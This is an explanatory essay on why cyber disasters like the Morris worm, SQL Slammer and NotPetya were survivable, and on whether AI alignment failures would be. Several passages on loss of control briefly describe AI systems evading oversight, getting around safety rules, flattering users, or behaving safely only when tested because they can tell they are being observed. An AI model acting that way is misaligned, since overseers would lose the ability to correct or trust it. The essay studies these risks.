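# Why major cyber disasters have been survivable, and whether AI failures would be

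## What makes a failure survivable, and why ask this about AI?

Computer security is the practice of protecting computers, networks and data from theft, damage and misuse. People have worked on it for more than half a century, but companies still sell software with flaws, attackers still find those flaws, and every few years a single attack or mistake reaches computers across the world. People repaired the machines and carried on after each of the best-known cases, which include the Morris worm of 1988, the NotPetya attack of 2017, the SolarWinds intrusion discovered in 2020 and the CrowdStrike outage of 2024.

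This history is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. No known technique guarantees alignment, but if security has stayed tolerable for decades without being solved, perhaps alignment can too. Whether that follows depends on why the security failures were survivable and whether AI failures would be.

### A problem that people manage instead of solving

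In *Providing Security With Insecure Systems*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010) imagined a Martian who lands on Earth, reads the news about break-ins and concludes that computing is in crisis. The Martian would have concluded the same ten, twenty or thirty years earlier. Security professionals had spent those decades predicting that some giant disaster, such as the bankruptcy of a major bank, would force a rethink, but it had not come. The 2008 financial crash had other causes, and the world economy had grown with the help of insecure computers.

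Odlyzko argued that people cannot build secure systems and would not put up with them if they could, because they want more flexibility than formal rules allow. They cope by tying computers to older protections such as laws, paper records and personal acquaintance. In a 2019 essay, whose abstract the security expert Bruce Schneier reprinted under the heading *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*, Odlyzko called this the "chewing gum and baling wire" approach and expected it to continue. Odlyzko held this view even after at least one very large attack, NotPetya, but still expected a disaster. In a 2019 interview with Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Odlyzko said there would "surely" be a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" some day, and that the useful question was how to recover from it quickly.

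The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose advice federal agencies and many companies follow, makes a similar admission. Its *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* (Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues, 2016) says that organisations cannot stop some attacks and that a plan built only on prevention is flawed. NIST's current advice on handling incidents, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), divides the work into six functions. Three (govern, identify, protect) prevent some incidents and prepare for others. The other three (detect, respond, recover) cover finding an incident, containing it and restoring what it damaged. Lessons from each incident feed back into the preparations. Nelson and colleagues call another incident "inevitable" and aim for "acceptable levels" of risk.

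Security is in this sense a managed problem. People never solve it, but they keep it tolerable by continually detecting and repairing failures and learning from them. Managing it has become harder. When NIST issued the previous version of its advice in 2012, most incidents were narrow and staff usually finished responding within a day or two. Nelson and colleagues report that recovery now often takes weeks or months.

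People compare alignment with security because both fields lack a complete solution and must plan for an intelligent opponent who searches for gaps. Dung and Mai (2025) observe in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that AI safety researchers increasingly rely on defence in depth, stacking several imperfect protections in the hope that one holds where another fails. Security teams have long worked this way.

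### Survivable and recoverable failures

A failure is survivable if society still functions afterwards and can act on what it learned, even if some losses are permanent. A failure is recoverable if people can largely undo its effects, so that the system works as it did before.

The difference is clear when data is stolen. Bartock and colleagues describe a fictional case in which an intruder uses stolen passwords to enter an organisation's network and copies customers' personal details. The recovery team rebuilds the servers, fixes the vulnerability and confirms that the intruder has gone. The computers then work as before, but the intruder still has the customers' details, and no repair can change that. The organisation pays for credit monitoring to protect its customers from fraud, and continues to operate.

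The American retailer TJX suffered one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions of dollars in fines, but its share price soon recovered, according to *Security Mindset*, an essay by a practitioner with more than twenty years in the field. The share price is a poor measure of the harm, which often falls on customers, but its recovery does show that a company can survive a loss that nobody can reverse.

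Recovery is also a gradient, according to Bartock and colleagues, with some systems working again while others are still down. At the extreme, an attack is so severe that the organisation goes out of business, and Bartock and colleagues suggest that managers work out in advance where that "point of no return" lies. A failure that the company cannot recover from is still survivable for society, because other companies carry on and can study what went wrong.

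### Four conditions for recovery

How a failure ends depends largely on four conditions. The damage ceiling is the most harm the failure can do if nobody stops it, which depends on what it can reach and what it does there. Containment time runs from the start of the failure until it stops spreading or doing new harm. Repair capacity is the people, tools and communications still available to fix what broke. A restorable state is a trusted copy or earlier condition that people can return the system to.

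Suppose ten accountants keep all their work on one file server. Every Friday evening, their office manager copies the server onto one of two backup tapes, alternating between them, and stores both in another building. One Tuesday morning, a wiper (malicious software that destroys data) starts erasing the server. An accountant notices within minutes and unplugs the machine, but the files are gone. The manager buys new disks, fetches Friday's tape and has everyone working again by Wednesday evening. The accountants redo Monday's lost work from paper and email.

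The damage ceiling would be higher if the office belonged to a hospital and the same server set the doses on patients' drug pumps. The manager could restore the server on Wednesday exactly as before, but if a patient had died on Tuesday, the failure would not be recoverable even though every step of the repair had worked. Odlyzko gives the faxed signature as an example of a low damage ceiling. Businesses went on accepting faxed signatures even though they are easy to forge, because one forgery can seldom do serious harm. A deal usually also involves meetings, phone calls and bank transfers, which a forger would have to fake as well.

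If the wiper on the accountants' server had instead damaged a few files a day and gone unnoticed for a month, the manager would have overwritten both tapes with copies containing damaged files, leaving no clean copy. The conditions are therefore not independent, because a long containment time can destroy the restorable state. Speed matters for the same reason. Odlyzko argues that computers make harmful actions cheaper, faster and more widespread, and that society has mostly coped by slowing things down, as it did with the telegraph and the aeroplane.

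Repair capacity can fail even when the data are safe. Suppose the attack is short and the tape is clean, but the manager left the firm last week, and the only instructions for the tape drive were on the server. The accountants then have an intact copy that none of them can use. Bartock and colleagues therefore advise organisations to set up communication channels that do not depend on their normal systems, which advanced attackers often monitor. Odlyzko, in the interview with Communications of the ACM, even recommended amateur radio.

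A more extreme case is the loss of the Viking 1 lander on Mars, which Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026) retells in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human. In 1982 NASA engineers sent the lander a software update to protect its ageing battery, and the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The engineers had built in a way to send repairs for faults, but after this fault the lander could no longer receive them, and the engineers never regained contact.

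Finally, if the office had its manager back but had left the tapes in a drive connected to the server, the wiper would erase them too, and the manager would have new disks but no data to restore to them. NIST (2024), in an overview of its security framework, advises organisations to keep at least one set of backups offline and to test that it can be restored. The copy also has to be trustworthy. Bartock and colleagues warn that if a team restores its directory of user accounts while an intruder still controls an administrator's account, the intruder keeps access despite the restoration.

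In every version of the story, the rest of society survives. Even if the office closes, accountants elsewhere can learn to keep their tapes in another building, and a nearby computer shop still sells disks. A failure would be unsurvivable only if the damage extended to the people and institutions that would otherwise help with the repair or learn from the failure.

### Misalignment and loss of control

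Concern about unsurvivable AI failures centres on misalignment and loss of control. A misaligned AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably stop or correct an AI system.

Writers on AI define "loss of control" in several ways, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares their definitions and finds no common one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as people losing the ability to "direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a review of the evidence by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its definition requires more: AI systems must operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be "either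 extremely costly or impossible".

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole emergency response scheme on the distinction between failures where regaining control is "extremely costly" and those where it is "impossible". In the first kind, people can still make repairs, so the failure may be survivable. The paper adds that even the second kind need not end in human extinction. Some of these failures might leave humanity alive but marginal indefinitely. That would not be survivable in the sense above, because people who cannot change their situation cannot act on what they have learned.

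The definition of loss of control closest to the four conditions comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) reports that this definition includes being unable to "revert the system to a previous safe state", the same problem the accountants had with their missing tape. The paper also warns that the term covers a wide range of events. A chatbot that gets around one of its own safety rules is technically a loss of control, but not a catastrophe.

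Misalignment and loss of control can occur separately. A chatbot that flatters its users when its developers wanted honest answers is misaligned, but the developers can still withdraw and retrain it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can also lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption. However, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, misalignment makes loss of control more likely if systems also have the necessary abilities, such as evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans.

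### The argument

The case against treating alignment as one more managed problem has four steps.

1. Managing a problem by learning from its failures requires surviving those failures.
2. Security failures have been survivable.
3. Some AI failures might not be.
4. So success in managing security does not show that people can manage alignment in the same way.

Alignment might still be manageable, or even easy. The argument removes only one reason for confidence, because security had an advantage that alignment may lack.

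Premise 1 sounds obvious, but how much it matters depends on how people learn. *Security Mindset* gives a first-hand account of testing one organisation's website every year and finding the same flaw each time, which let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. The developers kept blocking the latest version of the attack instead of fixing the cause. By this account, the whole software industry needed many examples before it understood the right fix, and alignment researchers will probably not get as many. But people also learn from tests, near misses and small accidents. If the main advances in security came from these, surviving the disasters mattered less than premise 1 suggests, so the history of those advances is the evidence to look at.

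The evidence for premise 2 is the record of large incidents, especially the four named at the start, and what limited the damage in each. But the attackers may have held back or made mistakes, in which case the good outcomes were partly luck. Losses from cyber incidents may also have a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large events make up much of the total. If so, we can infer little about the worst case from a few decades without a catastrophe.

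Three kinds of evidence bear on premise 3. The first is how AI failures have ended so far, and the second is whether people could shut down an AI system that had spread across many networks. The third is theoretical and concerns systems far more capable than today's. Yudkowsky argues that any theory of how to survive an AI able to kill everyone has to come from experiments on AI that can't. He argues that safe behavior in those experiments doesn't show that a more capable system would be safe, because that system can tell which situation it is in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records wide disagreement among experts about how likely loss of control is and how severe it would be. Premise 3 requires only a possibility, but how much anyone should worry depends on how likely it is.

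The step to the conclusion also has critics, including some who accept that there will be a first critical try, the first time an alignment failure would prevent any further attempt. One reply to Yudkowsky's essay describes the remaining dispute as being about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones. If most of it does, alignment researchers could learn much of what they need from the survivable failures of weaker AI before the first critical try.

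## What stopped the Morris worm and the faster worms after it?

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. The Morris worm of 1988 was the first to disrupt much of the Internet, and people removed it from most sites in about two days. SQL Slammer, in 2003, reached nearly every computer it could infect within ten minutes, before anyone could respond. A major reason both were survivable is that neither contained code to destroy data.

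### How the Morris worm spread

In 1988 the Internet connected about 60,000 computers, and its users were mainly researchers. Soon after 5 p.m. Eastern time on 2 November, Robert T. Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that could infect two common kinds of machine, VAX computers and Sun-3 workstations, if they ran certain versions of the Unix operating system. Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University who helped to fight the worm, later reconstructed how it worked. As Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, explained, it had four ways in:

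- A testing feature in the mail program let a distant computer send commands in place of an ordinary message.
- A program that answered questions about users had room for only a limited amount of text. The worm sent more than would fit, and the excess overwrote part of the program's memory with the worm's own instructions. This kind of flaw is called a buffer overflow.
- The worm guessed passwords. It began with the user's own name, forwards and backwards, then tried a built-in list of 432 words and finally the machine's online dictionary.
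- Many computers kept lists of trusted machines whose users could log in without a password, and the worm followed these lists from one machine to the next.

Once inside, a short program fetched the rest of the worm, which looked up the addresses of other computers and attacked them in turn.

Morris had included a check to stop copies from piling up on one machine. When one copy detected another, one of the two, chosen at random, was supposed to quit. But the copy chosen to quit did much of its password guessing before it stopped, and on a busy machine the check often failed. One copy in seven skipped the check and never quit, which Spafford thought was the main cause of the overload. Princeton's main computer crashed, and at the University of Utah, the number of processes waiting to run on one machine reached about 100, when fewer than 10 would have been normal.

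The overload did most of the harm, but it also exposed the worm. Two programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, found it shortly after 10 p.m. because they noticed an unusual load. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), an account by two members of the team that analysed the worm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), called the reinfection flaw critical to the worm's "failure". Without the flaw, the worm would probably have spread more slowly but gone unnoticed for longer.

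### How people removed it

Nobody was in charge of the Internet, so the response came from people who happened to know one another. A first warning went out to a mailing list at about 2:30 a.m. Just before 6 a.m., Keith Bostic at Berkeley sent out a fix for the mail program. He also advised renaming the compiler, which the worm needed to build itself on each new machine.

The repair was not enough because the worm had other ways in. On Thursday afternoon, staff at Purdue found it back on machines they had already patched. According to Spafford, people at Berkeley and MIT had known about this weakness, a buffer overflow, for more than twelve hours without publicising it. Bostic sent out a repair for it that evening, but the message arrived corrupted and many sites had to wait until the next day. Purdue staff then confirmed that creating a folder with the name the worm needed for one of its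 files was a much simpler defence.

Meanwhile, teams at MIT and Berkeley translated the worm's machine code back into a readable program. They wanted to know how it spread and whether it had secretly altered files or left behind code that would activate later. Both teams finished on Friday morning and found that it had done neither.

Repairs travelled over the same network as the worm. On Thursday morning, Purdue's machines were so overloaded that Spafford could not read the email containing Bostic's patch. Spafford suspected a hardware fault and asked for a restart. Many other sites deliberately disconnected. Eichin and Rochlis judged that complete disconnection protected a site, though at some inconvenience. They called switching off only the mail a "serious" mistake. It did not protect the site, because the worm had other routes, and it cut off information to that site and to others that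 received their mail through it.

At 3:34 a.m. Andy Sudduth of Harvard, whom Morris had telephoned, anonymously posted three steps for stopping the worm. One of them dealt with the buffer overflow, which nobody fighting the worm had yet identified. The message could have helped a great deal, but it took more than a day to get through because a major mail relay was down and the network was overloaded. MIT and Berkeley were able to work together because they never disconnected from the network.

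### How much damage it did

The following June, the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, published *Computer Security* (Hoy, Brewer and colleagues, 1989). It reported that the worm had infected up to 6,000 computers and disrupted most of the country's major research centres, and that people had eradicated it at most sites after two days. The GAO found no lasting damage. The worm had not destroyed or altered files, revealed passwords or intercepted private mail, and the main harm was lost computer and staff time. But experts told the GAO that a few changes to the program could have caused widespread damage. A slightly enhanced version could have erased files, or changed them for weeks without being detected.

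The figure of 6,000 infected machines is poorly supported. According to Eichin and Rochlis, two MIT officials told a television crew that the worm had infected perhaps 10% of MIT's 2,000 machines, which was "a pure guess", and reporters applied the same percentage to the whole Internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network told GAO that 1,000 to 3,000 was more likely. Spafford first estimated that the worm had infected under 5% of machines on the Internet, or fewer than 3,000. His later paper, *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, cited estimates of 3,000 to 6,000.

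The cost is even less certain. The same Harvard researcher put it between $100,000 and $10 million. The bottom of that range must be too low, because two laboratories alone, NASA's Ames Research Center and Lawrence Livermore, estimated losses of $72,500 and $100,000. Both estimates also exceed the range from the court case against Morris, which was $200 to $53,000 per site for the clean-up, according to eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* Still, even the highest estimates describe a few days of disruption and no permanent loss.

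### SQL Slammer

Slammer, also called Sapphire, began spreading shortly before 05:30 Universal Time on Saturday 25 January 2003. It exploited a buffer overflow in Microsoft's SQL Server database software, for which Microsoft had released a patch the previous year. Earlier worms such as Code Red, in 2001, had to open a connection to each possible victim and wait for a reply. Slammer was only 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet, so an infected machine could send copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies.

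*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) measured the worm's spread from traffic recorded at several networks, including one that was otherwise unused and so should have received almost none. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. After about three minutes, the worm was sending over 55 million probes a second across the Internet, and growth slowed because the networks had no more capacity. Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

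*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reported 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. This count is a lower bound because mistakes in the worm's code for picking random addresses meant that some copies never probed the networks the researchers were watching. The worm's traffic cut many sites off the Internet. Airlines cancelled flights, some Bank of America cash machines stopped working, and the emergency services in Bellevue, Washington, lost their data-entry terminals.

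### Why the response came too late

A simple formula shows how little time there was:

infected machines = the smaller of N0 × 2^(t/T) and K

N0 is the number of machines infected at the start, t is the time elapsed, T is the doubling time and K is the number of vulnerable machines. The number of infected machines doubles every T until all K are infected.

For Slammer, with N0 = 1, T = 8.5 seconds and K = 75,000, the formula gives about 130 infected machines after one minute, about 18,000 after two minutes, and all 75,000 after about 2 minutes and 18 seconds. The real worm took several minutes longer, partly because it clogged the networks it was using and partly because more of its probes reached already infected machines as it spread. Moore and colleagues describe the real pattern as a logistic curve, which starts out exponential and then gradually flattens, whereas growth in the formula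 stops suddenly.

System administrators reacted quickly by ordinary standards, and many sites were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour. This relieved the networks but, as Moore and colleagues point out, did not limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could. By the formula, halving the number of infections would have required stopping the worm worldwide within 2 minutes and 9 seconds, one doubling before the end.

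With a slower worm, an hour is plenty of time. Code Red doubled about every 37 minutes. At that rate, a worm that starts from one machine has infected about three after an hour and needs ten hours to reach 75,000.

The Morris worm was slower still, at least on average. At a meeting six days after its release, Clifford Stoll, an astronomer at Harvard, reported that about 1,000 machines had been infected by 4 a.m. on the first night, according to the National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988). Growing from one machine to 1,000 in eleven hours takes ten doublings, or one every 66 minutes. The first repair went out at about 6 a.m. If the worm infected between 1,000 and 3,000 machines in total, at least a third of the infections came before the repair. Even in 1988, people may have done more to shorten the disruption than to limit how far the worm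 spread.

Slammer's damage also depended on K, the number of vulnerable machines, and on what the worm did to each one. People could reduce K only beforehand, by installing Microsoft's patch. A larger K would have given them almost no extra time, because the worm in the formula needs only 28 more seconds to spread through ten times as many vulnerable machines. Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers who measured Slammer, told SpaceDaily that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of the machines it infected.

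### The four conditions in 1988 and 2003

The Morris worm could do only limited damage in 1988 because it could run on only two kinds of machine, mostly used for research, and classified military systems were on physically separate networks. By 2003 people had connected much more to the Internet and relied on it more, so even a worm with no destructive code could interfere with banks and emergency services.

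Containment time has two parts because a worm can keep doing harm after it stops spreading. Slammer stopped spreading within minutes, but its copies went on flooding networks until people blocked the traffic or restarted the machines. Blocking caused little disruption only because legitimate traffic rarely used the same channel. Moore and colleagues note that if Slammer had travelled through the channel used for web pages, blocking that channel might have done more harm than the worm.

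People could still repair their systems during both worms, though in 1988 this was partly luck. Experts attending a Unix workshop in Berkeley helped to analyse the worm because, as the National Computer Security Center put it, they "luckily happened to be in town". Berkeley also supplied its customers with source code, the human-readable form of a program, so a skilled administrator could repair a flaw without waiting for the manufacturer. Most companies did not supply source code, and some had still not sent out patches a month later. Los Alamos National Laboratory had no Unix expert on site, and its staff received conflicting instructions and struggled to tell which repair to trust. Participants at the post-mortem meeting concluded that if the network had gone down completely, there would have been no way to distribute repairs. Some places improvised; Lawrence Livermore, for example, handed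 out a memo to employees at its entrance gates.

Neither worm seriously tested whether systems could be restored from clean copies. A graduate student at MIT reloaded one machine's system software from tape to start from a known good copy, but by early Thursday afternoon had helped confirm that the worm had changed no files on a machine they inspected. With Slammer, administrators only had to restart the server and then patch it or close the channel, according to IT World Canada. Backups might not have been reliable if people had needed them. Participants at the post-mortem meeting on the Morris worm warned that a routine backup of an infected disk would have included the worm. In 2017, NotPetya destroyed data and properly tested whether systems could be restored.

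### Learning from the Morris worm

Those at the meeting recommended a permanent centre where people could report attacks and get fixes, an emergency channel that did not depend on the network, and training for system operators. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had created the Internet's first network, was already considering a response team. One of its staff had proposed the team in a memo, and on 14 November a senior DARPA official and the head of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University agreed to set it up, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015). DARPA announced the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) that December.

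Its CERT Coordination Center offered a single point of contact, open 24 hours a day, to supplement the informal network of experts (DeHart, 1989). Hoy and colleagues describe a core of five people who could call on more than 100 specialists. CERT could not give orders, so it depended on earning the trust of the sites it advised.

CERT is a clear case of people learning from a failure they had survived. After the worm, they realised that they had the expertise but no reliable way to share it, and within weeks they set up an organisation to do that. Some technical lessons also lasted. In 1988 any user could read the file of scrambled passwords, which made passwords easy to guess. By 2003 every modern version of Unix could hide the file.

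Other lessons did not last. Berkeley sent out a patch for a flaw in a file-transfer program in October 1988, and over the next two months intruders used that flaw to enter computers at Lawrence Livermore and at the Mitre Corporation, a research organisation. Livermore's supplier had not provided a patch for the machines they entered. Mitre had patched many of its computers, but not the one the intruders found. Fifteen years after the worm, Spafford concluded that the community had failed to learn from it, and noted that programmers had since produced hundreds of new buffer overflows. Slammer used one of them. CERT could help people coordinate a repair over hours or days, but Slammer needed only minutes to spread, and Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms would have to be automatic.

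## How did companies recover from NotPetya, which destroyed their data?

NotPetya was malware that destroyed data and spread by itself from computer to computer. On 27 June 2017 it disabled tens of thousands of computers at Maersk, a Danish shipping company, and tens of thousands more at Merck, an American drug maker. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not bring the files back. Companies recovered by rebuilding their computers and restoring whatever data the attack had missed, while their staff worked by hand. Maersk's recovery also depended on data from a server in West Africa, which survived because a power cut had taken the server offline before the attack.

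### How the attack worked

Businesses in Ukraine used an accounting program called M.E.Doc to send tax data to the government. By April 2017 attackers had broken into its developer's systems, and they later added a backdoor, a hidden way in, to the program's updates. This was a supply-chain compromise, an attack that reaches its victims through software or a supplier they trust. Merck's server in Ukraine checked for updates automatically and downloaded the backdoor, according to *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), a ruling by the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, in Merck's dispute with its insurers. The British and American governments later blamed the Russian military.

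NotPetya spread between computers in two main ways. It exploited flaws in Windows, including the one targeted by the EternalBlue exploit. It also stole administrators' login details from infected machines and used them to run itself on others.

Maersk had installed the patch for EternalBlue, but NotPetya could also spread in other ways. Adam Banks, Maersk's technology chief at the time, said in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief* that an administrator had logged on to the server running M.E.Doc the day before the attack. NotPetya stole that administrator's credentials, which gave it access to most of the network. Banks guessed that stricter limits on administrators' powers would have cut the number of affected machines from 55,000 to 400 or 500.

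On each machine, NotPetya encrypted the data, forced a restart, and showed a fake disk-repair screen and then a ransom note. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) calls the encryption irreversible. Banks has since said that Microsoft broke it, but only one device at a time, which was too slow to help Maersk.

### Why it reached companies far from Ukraine

Ukraine had about 75% of the reported infections, but NotPetya reached at least 64 countries, including Russia. Many multinational companies had their Ukrainian offices on the same internal network as their other offices, so one server in Ukraine could expose computers on every continent.

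At Merck, NotPetya infected about 10,000 machines within 90 seconds and 20,000 within five minutes. If it started from one machine, the number of infected machines doubled about 13 times to reach the first 10,000, or once every seven seconds. That is slightly faster than Slammer, though Slammer was spreading across the whole Internet.

Unlike Slammer, NotPetya mostly looked for machines on the victim's own network, so a company was fairly safe if it did not use M.E.Doc and had no network connection to a company that did. Barriers inside company networks probably helped too. Robert Knake, a cybersecurity specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, pointed out that many multinationals operated in Ukraine but only a few reported serious damage. Knake acknowledged in *Year in Review* that some of the others may have decided their losses were too small to report.

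Even the number of victims is uncertain. Maersk's chief executive, Søren Skou, put it at about 7,000 companies, while Andrew Powell, who became Maersk's security chief a year after the attack, put it at about 600.

### What Maersk lost

By most accounts, Maersk carried about a fifth of the world's seaborne trade. According to Banks, NotPetya spread through Maersk's network in seven minutes, until it "ran out of things to infect". It destroyed 49,000 laptops, about 3,500 of 6,200 servers and about 1,000 of 1,200 applications. At the Copenhagen office, only eight of 3,492 computers still worked.

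At Maersk, Banks ordered the whole network shut down, which took six to eight hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*. Maersk said in its *Interim Report for Q2 2017* (2017) that its response, including closing infected networks, had confined the malware to its container businesses. Six of its nine businesses carried on normally. But if NotPetya finished spreading within seven minutes, existing separations between the networks probably protected those six businesses more than the shutdown did.

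The potential damage was also smaller than the number of ruined computers suggests. Maersk kept control of its ships throughout, and no employees were hurt. Seventeen of its 76 port terminals had trouble with cranes or entry gates. Idaho National Laboratory says the malware also reached computers that ships used to communicate with ports, which is hard to reconcile with Skou's statement that ships operated normally.

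### The surviving copy of the directory

Maersk could recover data from backups because NotPetya attacked Windows and so did not infect the company's mainframes, Linux machines or main data storage. However, the index of what each backup contained was on an infected server.

The most serious loss was Active Directory, the Windows system that records user accounts and decides who may use what. About 150 Maersk servers held copies of this directory, but they were on the same network and ran the same software, so NotPetya destroyed almost all of them together. This was a common-mode failure, in which one fault disables many systems at once because they share a component. Powell told Dark Reading that Maersk had never thought it possible to lose both the main and backup directories (*Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms*).

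One copy survived because a power cut had taken its server offline. The best-known account, a 2018 magazine article by Andy Greenberg, placed the server in Ghana, according to The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the Most Devastating Cyber Attack in History*. The two Maersk executives who have discussed the episode publicly place the server in Lagos, Nigeria. One of them, Banks, led the recovery, so Lagos seems more likely, though he was speaking eight years later. All three accounts agree on the power cut and the single surviving copy.

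Banks says the power in Lagos was out for 48 hours. A local administrator removed the server's hard drive, and Maersk sent its corporate jet to collect them both. Rebuilding the directory still took nine days, according to Powell, who thought a company should aim for 24 hours.

The two executives disagree about how much this luck mattered. Powell said Maersk could recover only because of the Lagos copy, according to Riviera's *The threat of suffering collateral damage from state-backed cyber warfare*. Banks said the copy saved up to four weeks. Banks's version is more convincing, because Maersk still had much of its data and could presumably have recreated the accounts and permissions by hand. If so, the power cut sped up the recovery, but Maersk could have recovered without it.

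### How Maersk rebuilt its computers

Adam Banks, Maersk's head of technology, decided to rebuild the infected machines from a clean copy of the software instead of trying to remove the malware. About 2,000 of the company's technology staff worked on the recovery with 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM. Technicians trained sales and support staff to set up PCs, which left the technicians free to concentrate on harder jobs.

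Maersk improvised much of its recovery. It had planned to send the clean software to its offices on USB sticks, but no shop had enough. Instead, Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte sent it over their own networks to their local offices, where people copied it onto sticks. Maersk's internet phones did not work, so employees organised themselves in WhatsApp groups on their personal phones.

Maersk borrowed specialists from customers, suppliers and partners that NotPetya had not hit. It did so because even technology companies and consultants could not supply some of the skills it needed, Banks said in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec19 Interview*. If an attack had hit all of those companies at once, Maersk would have had far fewer people to call on.

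In January 2018 Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic Forum that the company had installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. His figures for servers and PCs roughly match Banks's, but his figure for applications is about twice Banks's 1,200, perhaps because the two executives counted them differently.

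The full recovery took longer than ten days. The Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017) is another source for the dates below.

| Date in 2017 | Stage of Maersk's recovery | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 28 June | Maersk contains the attack | Maersk |
| 29 June | Existing customers can book container shipments again | Maersk |
| 1 July | The closure of Maersk's Los Angeles terminal ends | Los Angeles Times |
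| 3–9 July | Container businesses gradually return to more normal operation | Maersk |
| About 10 July | All global applications work again | Idaho National Laboratory |
| About late September | The business is fully back online | Infosecurity Magazine |

Maersk may not have recovered everything. In its August slides for investors, Maersk (2017) reported that "all recoverable applications" were running, which suggests that some were not recoverable. It also reported no data loss "to third party", which rules out theft but not the permanent destruction of some of its own files.

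### How Maersk kept cargo moving

According to Ti Insight, Snabe said that volume fell by only 20% during the rebuilding and that staff handled the remaining 80% manually. Tacoma, Washington, supplies Alaska with groceries and building materials. Dockworkers there "did everything on paper", their union president told Fortune (2017). Unloading was very slow for two days.

The 20% figure is plausible. A 20% drop lasting two weeks would reduce a quarter's volume by about 3%, and Maersk Line, the container shipping business, reported a 2.5% fall for the third quarter. The comparison is rough because the worldwide container trade was growing by 5% at the time.

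Banks said that 95% of containers arrived on time, partly because port authorities let Maersk move goods for four weeks without customs clearance and file the papers later. The authorities agreed because Maersk had been open about the attack. They could suspend a rule for a company they knew, which is the kind of protection outside computers that Odlyzko described.

Powell said that for a time Maersk could not tell what was in its containers or where they should go, and that one European clothing retailer risked running out of stock. Maersk was better prepared to manage its physical assets, and staff used existing emergency procedures to prioritize refrigerated cargo. But Banks said the company had no plan for losing all its computers at once.

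Maersk estimated the cost at $200–300 million in August 2017 and later raised the lower end to $250 million. It still expected its underlying profit for 2017 to exceed the previous year's $711 million. Banks put the cost at $350 million in 2019 and at $700 million, not counting lost revenue, in 2025. Nobody has published an explanation for the increase.

After NotPetya, Maersk installed software that automatically disconnects suspicious devices. A related attack, Bad Rabbit, later infected a Maersk employee's computer in Russia but did not spread to the company's other devices. Banks and Powell concluded that backups connected to the network were not safe enough.

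### Merck's lost production

NotPetya infected more than 40,000 of Merck's machines and stopped production of some medicines. Merck's *2017 Form 10-K*, its annual report to investors, said that all its factories were working again but a backlog of orders remained. Merck could not fill some orders because of the lost production, so it lost about $260 million in sales in 2017 and expected to lose about $200 million more in 2018.

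The stoppage also contributed to a shortage of Gardasil 9, a vaccine against the virus that causes most cervical cancer, when demand was higher than expected. Merck borrowed doses from the US government's stockpile of childhood vaccines. It replaced some in 2017 and planned to return the rest in the second half of 2018. The government had planned the stockpile, so this part of the recovery depended little on luck. But until Merck returned the doses, fewer would have been available for another emergency.

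Insurance was also in place before the attack, but several insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded "hostile or warlike action". In 2023, nearly six years after the attack, a New Jersey appeals court ruled that the exclusion did not cover this kind of cyberattack. Eight insurers were still contesting the claim in that case. The court also noted that there was no evidence NotPetya had injured or killed anyone.

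### The disputed cost of NotPetya

Greenberg's article popularised the estimate that NotPetya cost $10 billion. It attributed the figure to a White House assessment, which Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, had confirmed. Knake cited a count of only $1.2 billion in losses that companies had reported by the end of 2017, but expected the true cost to be much higher, especially for businesses in countries near Russia.

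Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and doctoral researcher, tried to itemise the total in an essay for the Irregular Warfare Initiative and reached $4.9 billion. Merck accounted for about $1.7 billion of this, the delivery company FedEx for $1 billion and Ukraine for up to $560 million. Johansmeyer assumed that named victims with no published losses had lost very little. If he was right, it is hard to see who lost the other $5.1 billion, unless private companies and others that nobody counted did.

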